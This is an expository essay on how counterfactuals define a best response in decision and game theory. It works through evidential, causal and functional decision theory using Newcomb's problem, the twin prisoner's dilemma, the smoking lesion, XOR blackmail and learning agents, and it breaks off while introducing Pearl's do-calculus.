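# Counterfactuals in decision theory and the definition of a best response

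## Why a best response needs a counterfactual

Decision theory studies how an agent, meaning a person or anything else that can deliberate and act, ought to choose given what it believes and wants. Game theory studies the same question for several agents when what each one gets depends on what the others do. Both fields rank acts, and calling an act best means that no alternative would have turned out better. An agent that takes the best act never sees how the alternatives would have turned out, so it has to work that out with a counterfactual, a conditional of the form "if A were the case, C would be the case".

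Philosophers disagree about which conditionals an agent should use. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she evaluates an act by asking what she should expect on learning that she had taken it. Under causal decision theory (CDT), she asks what the act would cause and holds everything else fixed. Under functional decision theory (FDT), a more recent proposal, she supposes that her decision procedure selects the act, so that anyone who runs or accurately models the same procedure gets the same result. The three theories give the same advice for most everyday choices. Their advice diverges when someone else's behaviour is correlated with the agent's but not caused by it, and the same payoff table can then have one best response under one theory and the opposite response under another.

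### Acts, outcomes, utilities and probabilities

*Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Her two possible acts are taking it and leaving it at home. The world can be in one of two states, rain or no rain, and she can't control which. Each combination of an act and a state produces an outcome, which is what she cares about. She assigns each state a probability and each outcome a utility, a number that is higher the more she wants that outcome.

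| | Rain (probability 0.6) | No rain (probability 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take umbrella | dry but burdened: 5 | dry but burdened: 5 |
| Leave umbrella | wet: 0 | dry and unburdened: 10 |

An act's expected utility is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes. Taking the umbrella yields a utility of 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so taking it is the better choice.

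The utilities represent how far apart the outcomes are in value, as well as their order. If the walker gave the same outcomes utilities of 4, 2 and 8, their order would not change, but leaving the umbrella would now have the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. Decision theorists measure the distances between outcomes by asking about gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If she is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery ticket with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. That is 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. The choice of scale never affects which act has the highest expected utility.

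The probabilities are subjective, meaning they measure the agent's confidence. They too can be inferred from choices. Someone who would rather bet on heads than on tails for the same prize thinks heads is more likely. Decision theorists often use dollars to represent utility, as if a second million were worth as much to the agent as the first, and the puzzles about twins and predictors below do the same.

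### The open place in the formula

The umbrella case is easy because carrying an umbrella has no effect on the rain, so the walker can use the same 0.6 in both rows. A student in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* mistakenly treats an exam the same way. He reasons that he will either pass or not, and that studying is wasted effort in both cases, so he should not study. Suppose passing is worth 100 and the effort of studying is worth −10. If his chance of passing were fixed, not studying would be better by 10. But studying raises the chance, and if it goes from 0.3 to 0.9, studying is worth 90 − 10 = 80 and not studying is worth 30. Nobody in the dispute between decision theories sides with the student. To evaluate an act, he needs the probability of each outcome *if* he does that act.

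Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, the paper that sets out FDT, write the general rule with that "if" in plain view. The agent should choose the act a that maximises

EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o) · U(o)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, U(o) is the utility of o, and P(a ↪ o) is the probability that o comes about in the scenario in which the agent does a. (Their full version also lets the probability depend on what she has observed so far.) The hooked arrow stands for "if a, then". The formula leaves its meaning open, and until somebody supplies one there is nothing to calculate.

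The "if" of elementary logic is useless for comparing acts, because it makes "if A then C" true whenever A is false, and an agent leaves all but one of her possible acts undone. *Decision theory*, a LessWrong post about computing counterfactuals, quotes the philosopher Nelson Goodman's example of a piece of butter that was eaten yesterday and had never been heated. On the logical reading, it is true that the butter would have melted if heated to 150°F, and also true that it would not have. An agent who relied only on this reading would find every claim about the results of her untaken acts true, whether those results were good or bad.

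Stronger readings exist, and they conflict. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a rational woman who can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill but not both. If we learn that she took the $1, she probably had a good reason. Perhaps a strange man nearby is buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if she took the $100, she would have been $99 poorer had she taken the $1 instead. The first inference is conditioning, which means updating one's probabilities as if one had learned that she took the act, and the second is a counterfactual.

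Evidential theorists replace P(a ↪ o) with the ordinary conditional probability P(o | a). Causal and functional theorists both want a counterfactual there but disagree about which one. *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1981), an early statement of the causal theory, starts from the idea that a person weighing a major decision should ask, for each act, what would happen if he performed it. The banknote example shows that the two readings can put different numbers into the same formula. It does not settle the matter in Gibbard and Harper's favour, because it relies on an onlooker's ignorance of the woman's reasons, and someone who is deliberating usually knows her own.

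Decision theories share everything else in the formula. In the chapter *Evidential Decision Theory* of his book *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*, Joyce (1999) rejects the evidential theory as a guide to choice but keeps its whole account of valuing. He thinks its only mistake is the standpoint from which it has agents evaluate their acts. Yudkowsky and Soares quote his description of decision theories "as disagreeing about the epistemic perspective from which actions are to be evaluated".

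Joyce's remark rests on his proof that an agent whose preferences and beliefs satisfy certain axioms will act as if she were maximising expected utility. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal decision theory notes, the proof yields either the causal or the evidential theory, depending on how one interprets the probability in the expected utility formula. Yudkowsky and Soares add FDT as a further standpoint that the theorem allows. Because the theorem holds however that probability is interpreted, it lends support to all three theories but gives no reason to prefer one.

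### What the standard definition of a best response assumes

Game theorists seldom write the arrow at all, because their usual definition of a best response has already fixed what it means. Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, give the definition in its standard form. A player has beliefs about the others: a probability μ(t) for each combination t of strategies that they might be using. Her own strategy s is a best response to those beliefs if, for every alternative strategy s′ open to her,

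Σ μ(t) · u(s, t) ≥ Σ μ(t) · u(s′, t)

where both sums run over all the combinations t, and u is her payoff.

The same μ appears on both sides. When the player compares s with s′, she changes her own strategy but keeps the others' strategies and her beliefs about them fixed. Game theorists call this a unilateral deviation. Capraro and Halpern point out that the definition assumes this without stating it, and they propose a revised definition in which her beliefs may change with her choice. The assumption looks harmless for two strangers who cannot see or hear each other. But if the others' choices depend on hers, in whatever sense of "depend" turns out to matter, she repeats the student's mistake about the exam.

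### The prisoner's dilemma between twins

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both get more if both cooperate than if both defect. Yudkowsky and Soares open their paper with a version between psychological twins. An agent and her twin sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. They know that they reason in the same way and from the same considerations. The agent's payoffs are as follows, and the twin's mirror them.

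| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose first that the agent holds the twin's choice fixed. She does not know what it is, so she gives some probability q to the twin's cooperating and uses the same q for both of her own acts. Cooperating is then worth 1,000,000q dollars, and defecting is worth 1,001,000q + 1,000(1 − q) = 1,000,000q + 1,000 dollars. Defecting is worth $1,000 more for every value of q, so it is her best response under the standard definition. It also dominates cooperating, since it pays $1,000 more whichever act the twin chooses, but this argument depends on holding the twin's choice fixed.

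Now suppose that she lets the twin's choice vary with hers, and expects it to match her own with probability p. If she cooperates, she gets the million when the twin matches and nothing otherwise:

1,000,000p

If she defects, a match brings $1,000 and a mismatch $1,001,000:

1,000p + 1,001,000(1 − p) = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p

Cooperation is better when 1,000,000p exceeds 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p, which simplifies to p > 0.5005. At that threshold, each act is worth $500,500. When p is 0.6, cooperation is worth $600,000 and defection is worth $401,000. With a perfect twin, cooperation is worth $1,000,000 and defection is worth $1,000.

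The threshold goes back to Lewis (1979), who derived a more general form of it in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*. He allowed the chance of a match to differ between the two acts. Let A be that chance if the agent defects, B the chance if she cooperates, and r the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. Measured in millions, cooperating is worth B and defecting is worth r + (1 − A), because a defector is certain to get the thousand but gets the million only on a mismatch. Cooperating is therefore worth more when A + B > 1 + r, which means the average of A and B must exceed (1 + r)/2. With r = 0.001, this threshold is again 0.5005. A larger r raises it. If the small prize were worth half the large one, the average would have to exceed 0.75.

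People who cooperate and people who defect can use the same payoff table, hold the same beliefs about how alike the twins are, and do the arithmetic correctly, yet still choose differently. Lewis would defect however alike the players were, and however certain they were of deciding alike. His reason is a counterfactual. A player who defects is better off than he would have been if he had cooperated, since the other player would have done the same thing either way. Lewis can grant that p equals 1, and that two players who both think as he does will go home with $1,000 each, but he leaves p out of the calculation. A functional decision theorist holds that the two players are going through a single course of reasoning, so an agent who imagines it ending in "cooperate" has to imagine it ending that way in both rooms.

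### Newcomb's problem

Lewis's main claim was that this dilemma is Newcomb's problem, a famous puzzle about prediction, in a different setting. The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, an agent stands before two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor, who has been right 99 percent of the time in similar cases, put the million in box B if and only if the predictor expected the agent to take only box B. The predictor has since left, and box B is already full or empty. Should the agent take one box or two?

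The payoffs are the same as in the twins' table, with "twin cooperates" replaced by "predictor expected one box" and "agent defects" by "agent takes both". Lewis argued that the two problems do not differ in any important way. In each, the agent can take a sure thousand and may also get a million, but nothing she does now affects whether she gets the million. The prediction need not come before the choice. It could be made at the same time or afterwards, provided that the choice does not influence it. The obvious way to predict what somebody will do is to put a replica of her in the same situation and watch, and a fellow prisoner is a kind of replica, though usually a poor one.

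The threshold of 0.5005 applies to predictors as well as twins, so the puzzle requires a predictor only slightly better than chance, not one with a record of 99 percent. Lewis used this against philosophers who refuse to trust their intuitions about so contrived a case. He argued that real prisoner's dilemmas are common, and that with stakes like these they raise the same problem if a player thinks the other is even slightly more likely than not to choose as she does. If she doesn't think so, or if r is large, both calculations favour defection. Professional philosophers remain divided on the original puzzle. In a 2020 survey, 39 percent favoured taking both boxes and 31 percent favoured taking only one.

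### Three steps common to all the theories

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a procedure that an agent can follow whichever decision theory she accepts. She starts with a model of the world, M, which might be a full probability distribution or just a loose collection of beliefs. For each available act, she alters M to represent what the world would be like if she took that act. The altered model is her decision hypothetical for the act. She then calculates the expected utility of each act from its hypothetical and chooses the act for which it is highest.

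The agent builds the hypotheticals from her beliefs and uses them as tools. She does not believe that she will both cooperate and defect, and she need not think that the two scenarios exist somewhere. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the hypotheticals to notes on scratch paper, which may be very sketchy and which she throws away once she has chosen. The theories differ over what she must put into M (probabilities alone, or also a map of what causes what, or also a map of what depends on what logically) and over how she may alter it. In the twins' case, everyone can agree that the twins are in separate rooms, do not communicate and think the same way. The disagreement is over whether the agent, when she supposes that she cooperates, should also change what she supposes about her twin.

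## Conditioning on the act: evidential decision theory

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed the evidential rule in *The Logic of Decision*. An agent who follows it chooses the act a that maximises

V(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o)

where the conditional probability P(o | a) is the probability of o and a together, divided by the probability of a. To build her decision hypothetical for an act, she throws out every possibility in which she does not do it and rescales the rest so that their probabilities add up to 1. She needs no map of what causes what. V(a) measures how good the news would be if she learned that she had done a.

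In Newcomb's problem, if she takes only box B, there is a 99 percent chance that the predictor foresaw it and put the million there:

V(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = $990,000

If she takes both, the predictor probably foresaw that too:

V(both boxes) = 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = $11,000

So she takes one box. (In one passage Yudkowsky and Soares print the first figure as $999,000, a slip, since they get $990,000 from the same probabilities a few pages later.)

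The argument that taking both boxes dominates sorts the possibilities by what the predictor expected, and she replies that her act bears on the probability of each. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* traces the whole dispute to the meaning of independence. Both camps want the states in a decision table to be independent of the acts, but evidential theorists mean probabilistically independent and causal theorists mean causally independent. If she sorts instead by whether the predictor was right, the probability that it was right is 0.99 whatever she does. When the predictor is right, one box pays $1,000,000 and both pay $1,000. When it is wrong, one box pays nothing and both pay $1,001,000, so neither act dominates.

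### The smoking lesion

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, write Jeffrey's rule in a form that makes its peculiarity easy to see. They split the facts about the world into those that the act can influence, C, and those that it cannot, K:

V(A) = Σ P(K | A) · Σ P(C | K, A) · U(K, C, A)

The outer sum runs over the possible K and the inner sum over the possible C. A causal theorist would replace P(K | A) with P(K) and change nothing else. With P(K | A), the agent lets her act change the probability she assigns to things the act cannot affect. Conditioning preserves every correlation between act and world, whether it comes from a cause, a predictor, a shared origin or coincidence.

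The philosopher Brian Skyrms devised a case in which conditioning on the act looks like a mistake. In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer. A lesion of the arteries makes people love smoking and gives 99 percent of those who have it a fatal cancer. One percent of people without the lesion get the cancer. An agent who cannot tell whether she has the lesion values smoking at $1,000 and escaping the cancer at $1,000,000.

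Let s be the probability that she has the lesion if she smokes, and r the probability if she refrains. Her chance of escaping cancer is 0.99 − 0.98s if she smokes and 0.99 − 0.98r if she refrains, so refraining has the higher value when 980,000(s − r) exceeds 1,000. A gap between s and r of just over a tenth of a percentage point is enough. If everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does, refraining is worth $990,000 and smoking $11,000, exactly as in Newcomb's problem. But refraining has no effect on whether she has the lesion, so she gives up $1,000 and does nothing to prevent cancer.

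Statisticians call this confounding. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) separates two averages that are easy to confuse in health data. One is the average utility of the people who actually smoke, and the other is the average utility that would result if an intervention made everybody smoke. An evidential agent uses the first. Sjölander also wants theorists to distinguish an agent's model of a population from the facts about it, and the smoking lesion shows why. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that nobody would smoke in a population of evidential agents, so smoking could not be correlated with the lesion. The agent's belief in the correlation is therefore accurate only if the people around her decide differently than she does. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the problem badly confused and advise philosophers to abandon it.

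### The tickle defence and ratification

Evidential theorists have two well-known replies, and both aim to show that a careful evidential agent would smoke.

Ellery Eells argued that she knows more about herself than the story includes. The lesion leads people to smoke by making them want to, and she can notice that she wants to. Suppose she feels the craving (the "tickle") and 90 percent of people who feel it have the lesion. Some of them smoke and others resist, for reasons unrelated to the lesion, such as willpower or the price of cigarettes. Once she notices the craving, her choice gives her no further evidence about the lesion, so s and r are both 0.9. Smoking is worth $109,000 and refraining $108,000, so she smokes.

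The defence works if the lesion affects her choice only through her desires and beliefs, and if she knows what those are. Yudkowsky and Soares build their formal version of the problem so that she doesn't know her own desires. Eells objected that this is contrived, and they agree with him.

Jeffrey's own reply, ratification, separates deciding from acting. The agent imagines she has made her final decision but might still slip and do something else. She keeps a decision only if, supposing she has made it, she would still choose to carry it out. Suppose she has decided to refrain. Her decision is evidence about the lesion, but whether she then carries it out is no further evidence, so smoking is worth $1,000 more than refraining and her decision fails. If she has decided to smoke, smoking is again worth $1,000 more, so that decision passes.

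However, both replies also tend to change her answer to Newcomb's problem. Suppose that the predictor foresaw her decision but could not foresee a slip in carrying it out. If she has decided to take one box, box B is full with probability 0.99, and she expects $990,000 from taking it alone and $991,000 from taking both. If she has decided to take both, she expects $11,000 from doing so and $10,000 from taking only box B. Only the decision to take both boxes is therefore ratifiable. The tickle defence also leads her to take both if the predictor relied on an inclination that she can detect in herself. An evidential theorist who uses either reply to defend smoking then loses the $990,000 that attracted many people to the theory. Isaacs and Levinstein add an older objection, that in some problems a ratifiability requirement forbids every available act.

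### Acts the agent does not expect to take

Neither reply addresses a problem in the formula itself. Suppose an agent can take $1 or $100 and is certain that she will take the $1. Taking the $100 then has probability zero, so calculating P(o | a) for that act means dividing by zero. Under the usual convention she ignores such acts, so she takes the $1. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) observe in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that this problem affects any deterministic agent that describes itself accurately enough, because it assigns probability zero to every act except the one it will take.

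The natural remedy is to leave her slightly unsure what she will do, since a stray cosmic ray might always flip a switch in her brain. In the cosmic ray problem, Yudkowsky and Soares show that she can still choose badly with this uncertainty. If a ray makes her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, she must pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. Suppose she believes that she will take the $1 unless a ray strikes. Taking the $100 would then mean that she had been hit, so it is worth 100 − 1,000 = −$900. She therefore takes the $1, which makes her belief about herself true.

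An agent who starts out expecting to take the $100 has no such problem. Only a ray could explain her taking the $1, so that act is worth −$999 to her and she takes the $100. Each agent does what she expected to do, and the one who takes the $1 ends up $99 poorer. Knowing her own desires does not help the poorer agent, because they do not mediate the correlation between the ray and her act. Ratification does not help her either. Once she has decided on the $1, only a ray could make her take the $100, so she still prefers the $1. Jeffrey's rule does not rule out expecting to take the $1, and an agent who expects to take it will do so, although a defender can fairly ask how a sensible person would come to expect that of herself.

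### XOR blackmail

The agent loses money by accident in the cosmic ray case, but Soares and Fallenstein describe a way to take it from her deliberately. An artificial agent that trades shares assigns a 0.4 percent probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who is always honest, and who can predict the agent perfectly from its source code, finds out whether there is a scandal. He then sends a message asking for $100 million, but only if exactly one of two things is true: there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. He explains all this in the message. The problem is now known as XOR blackmail, after "exclusive or" (XOR), the logical term for "exactly one of the two".

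| | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that would pay | message arrives, loses $100 million | no message, loses $150 million |
| Agent that would refuse | no message, loses nothing | message arrives, loses $150 million |

When the message arrives, an evidential agent compares its losses conditional on each act. If it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million. If it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million, so it pays. But paying has no effect on whether the scandal has happened. On average over both columns, an agent that would pay loses 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = $100.2 million, and an agent that would refuse loses 0.004 × 150 = $0.6 million.

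The tickle defence fails here because the scandal does not influence the agent's desires, so the agent has no hidden cause to detect in itself. The correlation exists because the researcher chose when to write, and it remains however well the agent knows its own mind. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2017) draws the general conclusion that the changes that let an evidential agent smoke in the lesion case cannot protect it from XOR blackmail.

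For ratification, that conclusion depends on what the researcher predicts. If he infallibly predicts the act, an agent that has decided to pay and imagines refusing at the last moment must also imagine a scandal, so it sticks to its decision. If he predicts the decision and could miss a failure to carry it out, the message together with a decision to pay means there is no scandal. Refusing at the last moment would then save $100 million, so the decision to pay fails Jeffrey's test. The same distinction matters in Newcomb's problem, where a decision to take one box passes the test if the predictor infallibly foresees the act. Blackmail is therefore no harder for ratification than Newcomb's problem is, although it is much harder for the tickle defence.

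David Lewis accused evidential theorists of recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news", like an ostrich with its head in the sand. Isaacs and Levinstein report that Arif Ahmed, the theory's best-known current defender, would call a theory ostrich-like only if it told people to tamper directly with their own beliefs, for instance by taking a pill that makes everything seem fine, and evidential theorists don't recommend that. His reply defends the theory against the ostrich comparison, but an agent that follows the theory still pays the blackmailer.

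A more substantial defence is that evidential agents end up richer. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, quotes a version by Ahmed and Huw Price, who argue from the higher average returns of one-boxers in Newcomb problems. In XOR blackmail, that argument depends on which agents are counted, since those that pay lose less among agents that receive the message, but those that would refuse lose far less among all the agents the researcher might write to. Weatherson doubts that such comparisons show much, because for almost any two theories someone can invent cases that favour each. He gives a case with a series of choices in which evidential agents predictably do worse than causal ones.

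*Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail* (Treutlein, 2017) changes the agent's beliefs and keeps its decision rule. If the researcher predicts the agent by simulating it, the agent cannot tell whether it is the original or the simulation. It should then reason as if it does not yet know where it is in the scenario, and from that standpoint a reputation for refusing is worth having. This works only if the simulation is detailed enough to leave the agent in doubt, and the researcher might instead infer the agent's choice from its source code.

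Isaacs and Levinstein prefer a case with no predictor. Kidnappers toss a fair coin and will torture John if it lands tails. A light in his cell then flashes twice, green for heads or red for tails, and each flash has a 90 percent chance of matching the coin. His memory is wiped between flashes. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to make any later flash red as well, and he is sure that he always makes the same choice. When he sees red, his probability of torture is 0.9 if he doesn't pay. If he does pay, the flash may be rigged or may have followed a green one, so the probability is between 0.5 and 0.9. An evidential agent therefore pays to make the warning less informative. Isaacs and Levinstein admit that the calculation relies on a disputed view of how to update when one doesn't know what time it is, and that a ratifiability requirement would plausibly change the verdict.

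### What trial-and-error learners estimate

An agent can learn to condition on its acts even if no one programmed Jeffrey's rule into it. Suppose a learning program plays Newcomb's problem thousands of times, keeps a running average of the payoffs that followed each act, and usually chooses the act with the higher average. Each average estimates the payoff given the act, regardless of why the act and the payoff are connected. If the predictor foresees each individual act with 99 percent accuracy, the averages approach $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, so the program learns to take one box. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past*, proves more generally that an agent ends up following EDT if it repeats the acts that were followed by high rewards in similar problems.

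The match breaks down when the predictor responds to the agent's policy, meaning the probabilities with which it picks its acts. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) analyses this case. In its version, the opaque box holds 10 or nothing and the transparent box holds 5. If the agent takes one box with probability p, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability p. One-boxing then yields 10p on average and two-boxing yields 10p + 5. A learner that compares acts under its current policy always finds two-boxing better by 5, so it shifts towards two-boxing and finishes with 5 per round. Yet the policy as a whole earns 5 + 5p on average, which reaches its maximum of 10 when the agent always takes one box. The policy plays the same part as the craving in the tickle defence, because once it is fixed, the act gives no further evidence about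 the prediction.

Bell and colleagues proved that this holds generally. If a learner comes to choose only the acts it values most highly, and its estimates become accurate if its policy settles down, then any policy it settles on is ratifiable, meaning that every act in the policy has the highest expected reward given that policy. Jeffrey proposed ratifiability as a standard of rationality, and here it limits which policies a learner can settle on. A learner that stops trying alternatives can still get stuck on one-boxing, because it no longer finds out what two-boxing would pay. Other learners never settle. In one of the paper's problems, the only ratifiable policy is to mix three acts equally, and a standard type of learner is pushed away from that mixture whenever it gets close.

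One way out is to evaluate whole policies instead of single acts. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built such an agent and gave it a Newcomb problem with prizes of 10 and 1. It took one box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 0.55, the threshold that Jeffrey's rule gives for those prizes. But Aryal and colleagues told the agent the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, so they tested its choices but not its ability to learn. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) covers learning by several agents at once, each of which treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. If their initial beliefs give some weight to the truth, these agents provably converge to an equilibrium in which each one's play is close to optimal given its own beliefs, including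 what its choice tells it about the others. This allows cooperation between similar agents that the standard definition of a best response excludes.

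## Holding fixed what the act does not cause: causal decision theory

A causal theorist can agree with the evidential agent that refusing to pay the blackmailer would be bad news. She denies that this is a reason to pay, because paying would not prevent the scandal. She builds her decision hypothetical for an act by changing the act and whatever it would cause, while holding everything else fixed. Making this rule precise requires an account of what makes a counterfactual true, and causal theorists have stated the rule in several ways.

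### Closest worlds and backtracking

The philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis worked out the standard account in the late 1960s and early 1970s. It uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been. To evaluate "if A were the case, C would be the case", we take the worlds where A is true, pick out those most like the actual world, and check whether C is true in them. This gives the right answer for Goodman's unheated butter. In the closest worlds where someone heated it to 150°F, butter still melts at its usual temperature, so "it would have melted" is true and "it would not have melted" is false. If A is already true, the closest world is the actual one, and the counterfactual is true exactly when C is.

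Stalnaker and Lewis disagreed about counterfactuals when several worlds tie for closest to ours. If nobody tossed a fair coin, a world in which it was tossed and landed heads seems no closer to ours than one in which it was tossed and landed tails. Stalnaker held that either "it would have landed heads" or "it would have landed tails" must be true, though it may be indeterminate which. Lewis required the consequent to be true in all the closest worlds, so for him neither counterfactual is true.

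Both accounts leave open which resemblances count. Suppose a man is standing on a high roof with no net below. An onlooker says that he would die if he jumped. The man answers that he has no wish to die, so if he jumped, there would be a net and he would live. Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, takes this example from the philosopher Frank Jackson and argues that neither speaker has said anything false, because they hold different things fixed. The onlooker holds fixed the missing net and asks what the jump would lead to, while the man holds fixed his wish to live and asks what must have led to the jump. The man's claim is a backtracking counterfactual, since it changes the past to accommodate the supposed act. Jackson thought the man was wrong. Whichever of them is right about what the English sentences mean, only the onlooker's reading helps someone decide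 whether to jump.

Gallow calls the onlooker's kind a causal counterfactual. It holds fixed everything that the supposed act does not causally influence. (Lewis let the past differ only just before the act, through a small violation of the laws of nature.) In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, imagine that someone has taken both boxes and found $1,000. On the backtracking reading, if she had taken one box, the predictor would have foreseen it and she would have $1,000,000. On the causal reading, box B would still have been empty and she would have nothing. An agent who used backtracking counterfactuals would therefore take one box, so causal theorists can recommend taking both only if they insist on the causal reading.

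### From counterfactuals to dependency hypotheses

Stalnaker, and Gibbard and Harper, gave the earliest and simplest version. With □→ for the causal counterfactual, the agent should choose the act A that maximises

Σ P(A □→ O) · U(O)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes O. This fills the open place in the general formula with the probability that a counterfactual is true.

The rule works only if, for every act, there is a definite outcome that the act would have. *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* (Gallow 2024) illustrates the problem with a bet on a future coin toss. The bet costs $100 and pays $1 if the coin lands heads, so if you took it, you would lose either $99 or $100. But if Lewis is right about ties, it is neither true that you would lose $99 nor true that you would lose $100. Both counterfactuals then have probability zero, so both terms of the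 sum are zero. The rule therefore values the bet at 0, the same as declining it, and permits you to pay $100 for a chance of winning $1.

A second difficulty concerns how the agent describes the possibilities. The blog post *An argument against some causal decision theories* gives the example of someone who enjoys walking in dry weather (worth 5) and hates walking in the rain (worth −5). It is raining, and she is 80 percent sure that she will stay in. She divides the possibilities into rain and no rain, but describes the second as "either it isn't raining, or I walk if and only if I don't actually walk". The added clause can't be true of the actual world, so she gives the whole description the value of a dry walk. But if she is in fact going to stay in, then in the closest world where she walks, she walks and does not *actually* walk, so the clause is true there whether or not it is raining.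 She therefore gives at least 0.8 probability to "if I walked, that description would be true", values walking at 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 3 or more, and goes out in the rain. The argument fails if every outcome in the sum must settle everything the agent cares about, a condition that Gallow states explicitly. Her description of the second possibility violates this condition because it covers both wet and dry walks.

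Lewis handled the coin by moving the chances inside the counterfactual. It may be indeterminate how the coin would land, but it is determinate that it would have a 50 percent chance of landing heads. He called a full specification of how the things the agent cares about depend on her available acts a dependency hypothesis. In Newcomb's problem there are two: one gives what each choice would pay with box B full, and the other what each would pay with it empty. Her choice has no influence on which hypothesis is true, so she uses the same probabilities for both acts. She should maximise

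Σ P(K) · V(A and K)

where the sum runs over the dependency hypotheses K, and V is Jeffrey's measure, the utility that she expects on learning that A and K are both true. For the coin bet there is one hypothesis, which gives a loss of $99 and a loss of $100 equal chances. The bet is worth −$99.50, so she declines it.

Brian Skyrms used the same formula but mistrusted counterfactuals because they are ambiguous. His hypotheses specify the causally relevant facts that the agent cannot influence when she decides, so replacing P(K | A) with P(K) was enough to turn Jeffrey's rule into a causal one. Gallow proves that the two versions give the same values if each hypothesis together with an act fixes the chances of the outcomes, the agent's beliefs follow those chances, and one set of hypotheses is a finer division of the other.

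Lewis's rule conditions on the act within each hypothesis, so it is undefined when an act and a hypothesis together have probability zero. For example, if the agent thinks the predictor is infallible, taking both boxes has probability zero given that box B is full. Lewis replied that no rational agent is ever that certain. This reply does not help if the combination is impossible, and *The Faulty Signal Problem* (Listwa 2018) describes such a case. A man has a remote control with two buttons that send signals back in time, and a short circuit can make either button send the second button's signal. On Lewis's way of grouping worlds, one of the dependency hypotheses is true in no world where the man presses the second button, so the rule assigns that act no value. The case relies on backward causation, which is exotic, but Lewis thought it possible.

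### Imaging

J. Howard Sobel and James Joyce gave the most general version, which avoids the silence by replacing conditioning altogether. An agent who images on an act, instead of conditioning on it, discards no world's probability. She moves it to the world, or worlds, that would obtain there if she did the act. Let I(v, A, w) be the share of world v's probability that moves to world w. After imaging on A, the probability of w is

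P_A(w) = Σ P(v) · I(v, A, w)

where the sum runs over all worlds v, and she should choose the act with the highest Σ P_A(w) · U(w).

Suppose an agent facing the 99 percent predictor thinks she is equally likely to take one box or both. The table shows how her probabilities change when she supposes that she takes one box.

| World | At the start | After conditioning | After imaging |
|---|---|---|---|
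| One box, B full | 0.495 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| One box, B empty | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Both boxes, B full | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| Both boxes, B empty | 0.495 | 0 | 0 |

When she images on taking one box, the 0.495 probability in the bottom row moves to the world where she takes one box and box B is still empty. Taking one box then has an expected value of $500,000. By the same procedure, taking both boxes has an expected value of $501,000.

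Imaging also allows for acts whose outcomes have no determinate chances. Joyce asks for the chance that an extra child, whom you never have, would have grown up to be a dentist. He thinks there is no such number, because nothing in the actual facts would make one reasonable. In such cases he only limits the range of the agent's imaged probability. If she is 60 percent sure that an act would give some result a chance of one half, and 40 percent sure that there is no fact about its chance, her imaged probability for the result can be anything between 0.3 and 0.7.

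The three rules usually agree. If every act has a definite outcome and the outcomes settle everything of value, the second rule assigns each act the same number as the first. The third agrees with the second if the shares in imaging are the chances that the act would produce and the agent has no inside knowledge of how chance events will turn out. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Letters from Long Ago*, describes what happens without this last condition. An agent is sure that an act would give a good result a chance of one half, but she has a hunch that the result will come about if she does the act. Suppose the result is worth $100 and, because of her hunch, she gives it a probability of 0.6 if she does the act. Lewis's rule values the act at $60, because it conditions on the act and so includes her hunch. Sobel's rule values it at $50, because it uses only the chance. If she could have a sure $55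 instead, the two rules would rank the options differently. Lewis thought that such cases were stranger than Newcomb's problem and had no firm view about them.

### Intervening on a graph

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a way of calculating causal hypotheticals without comparing worlds. The agent draws a graph with a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those that it directly influences. To intervene on a variable, she sets it by hand, ignores the arrows that lead into it, and recomputes only what lies downstream. Pearl writes this operation as "do", and a causal agent maximises

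Σ P(s | do(A)) · U(A, s)

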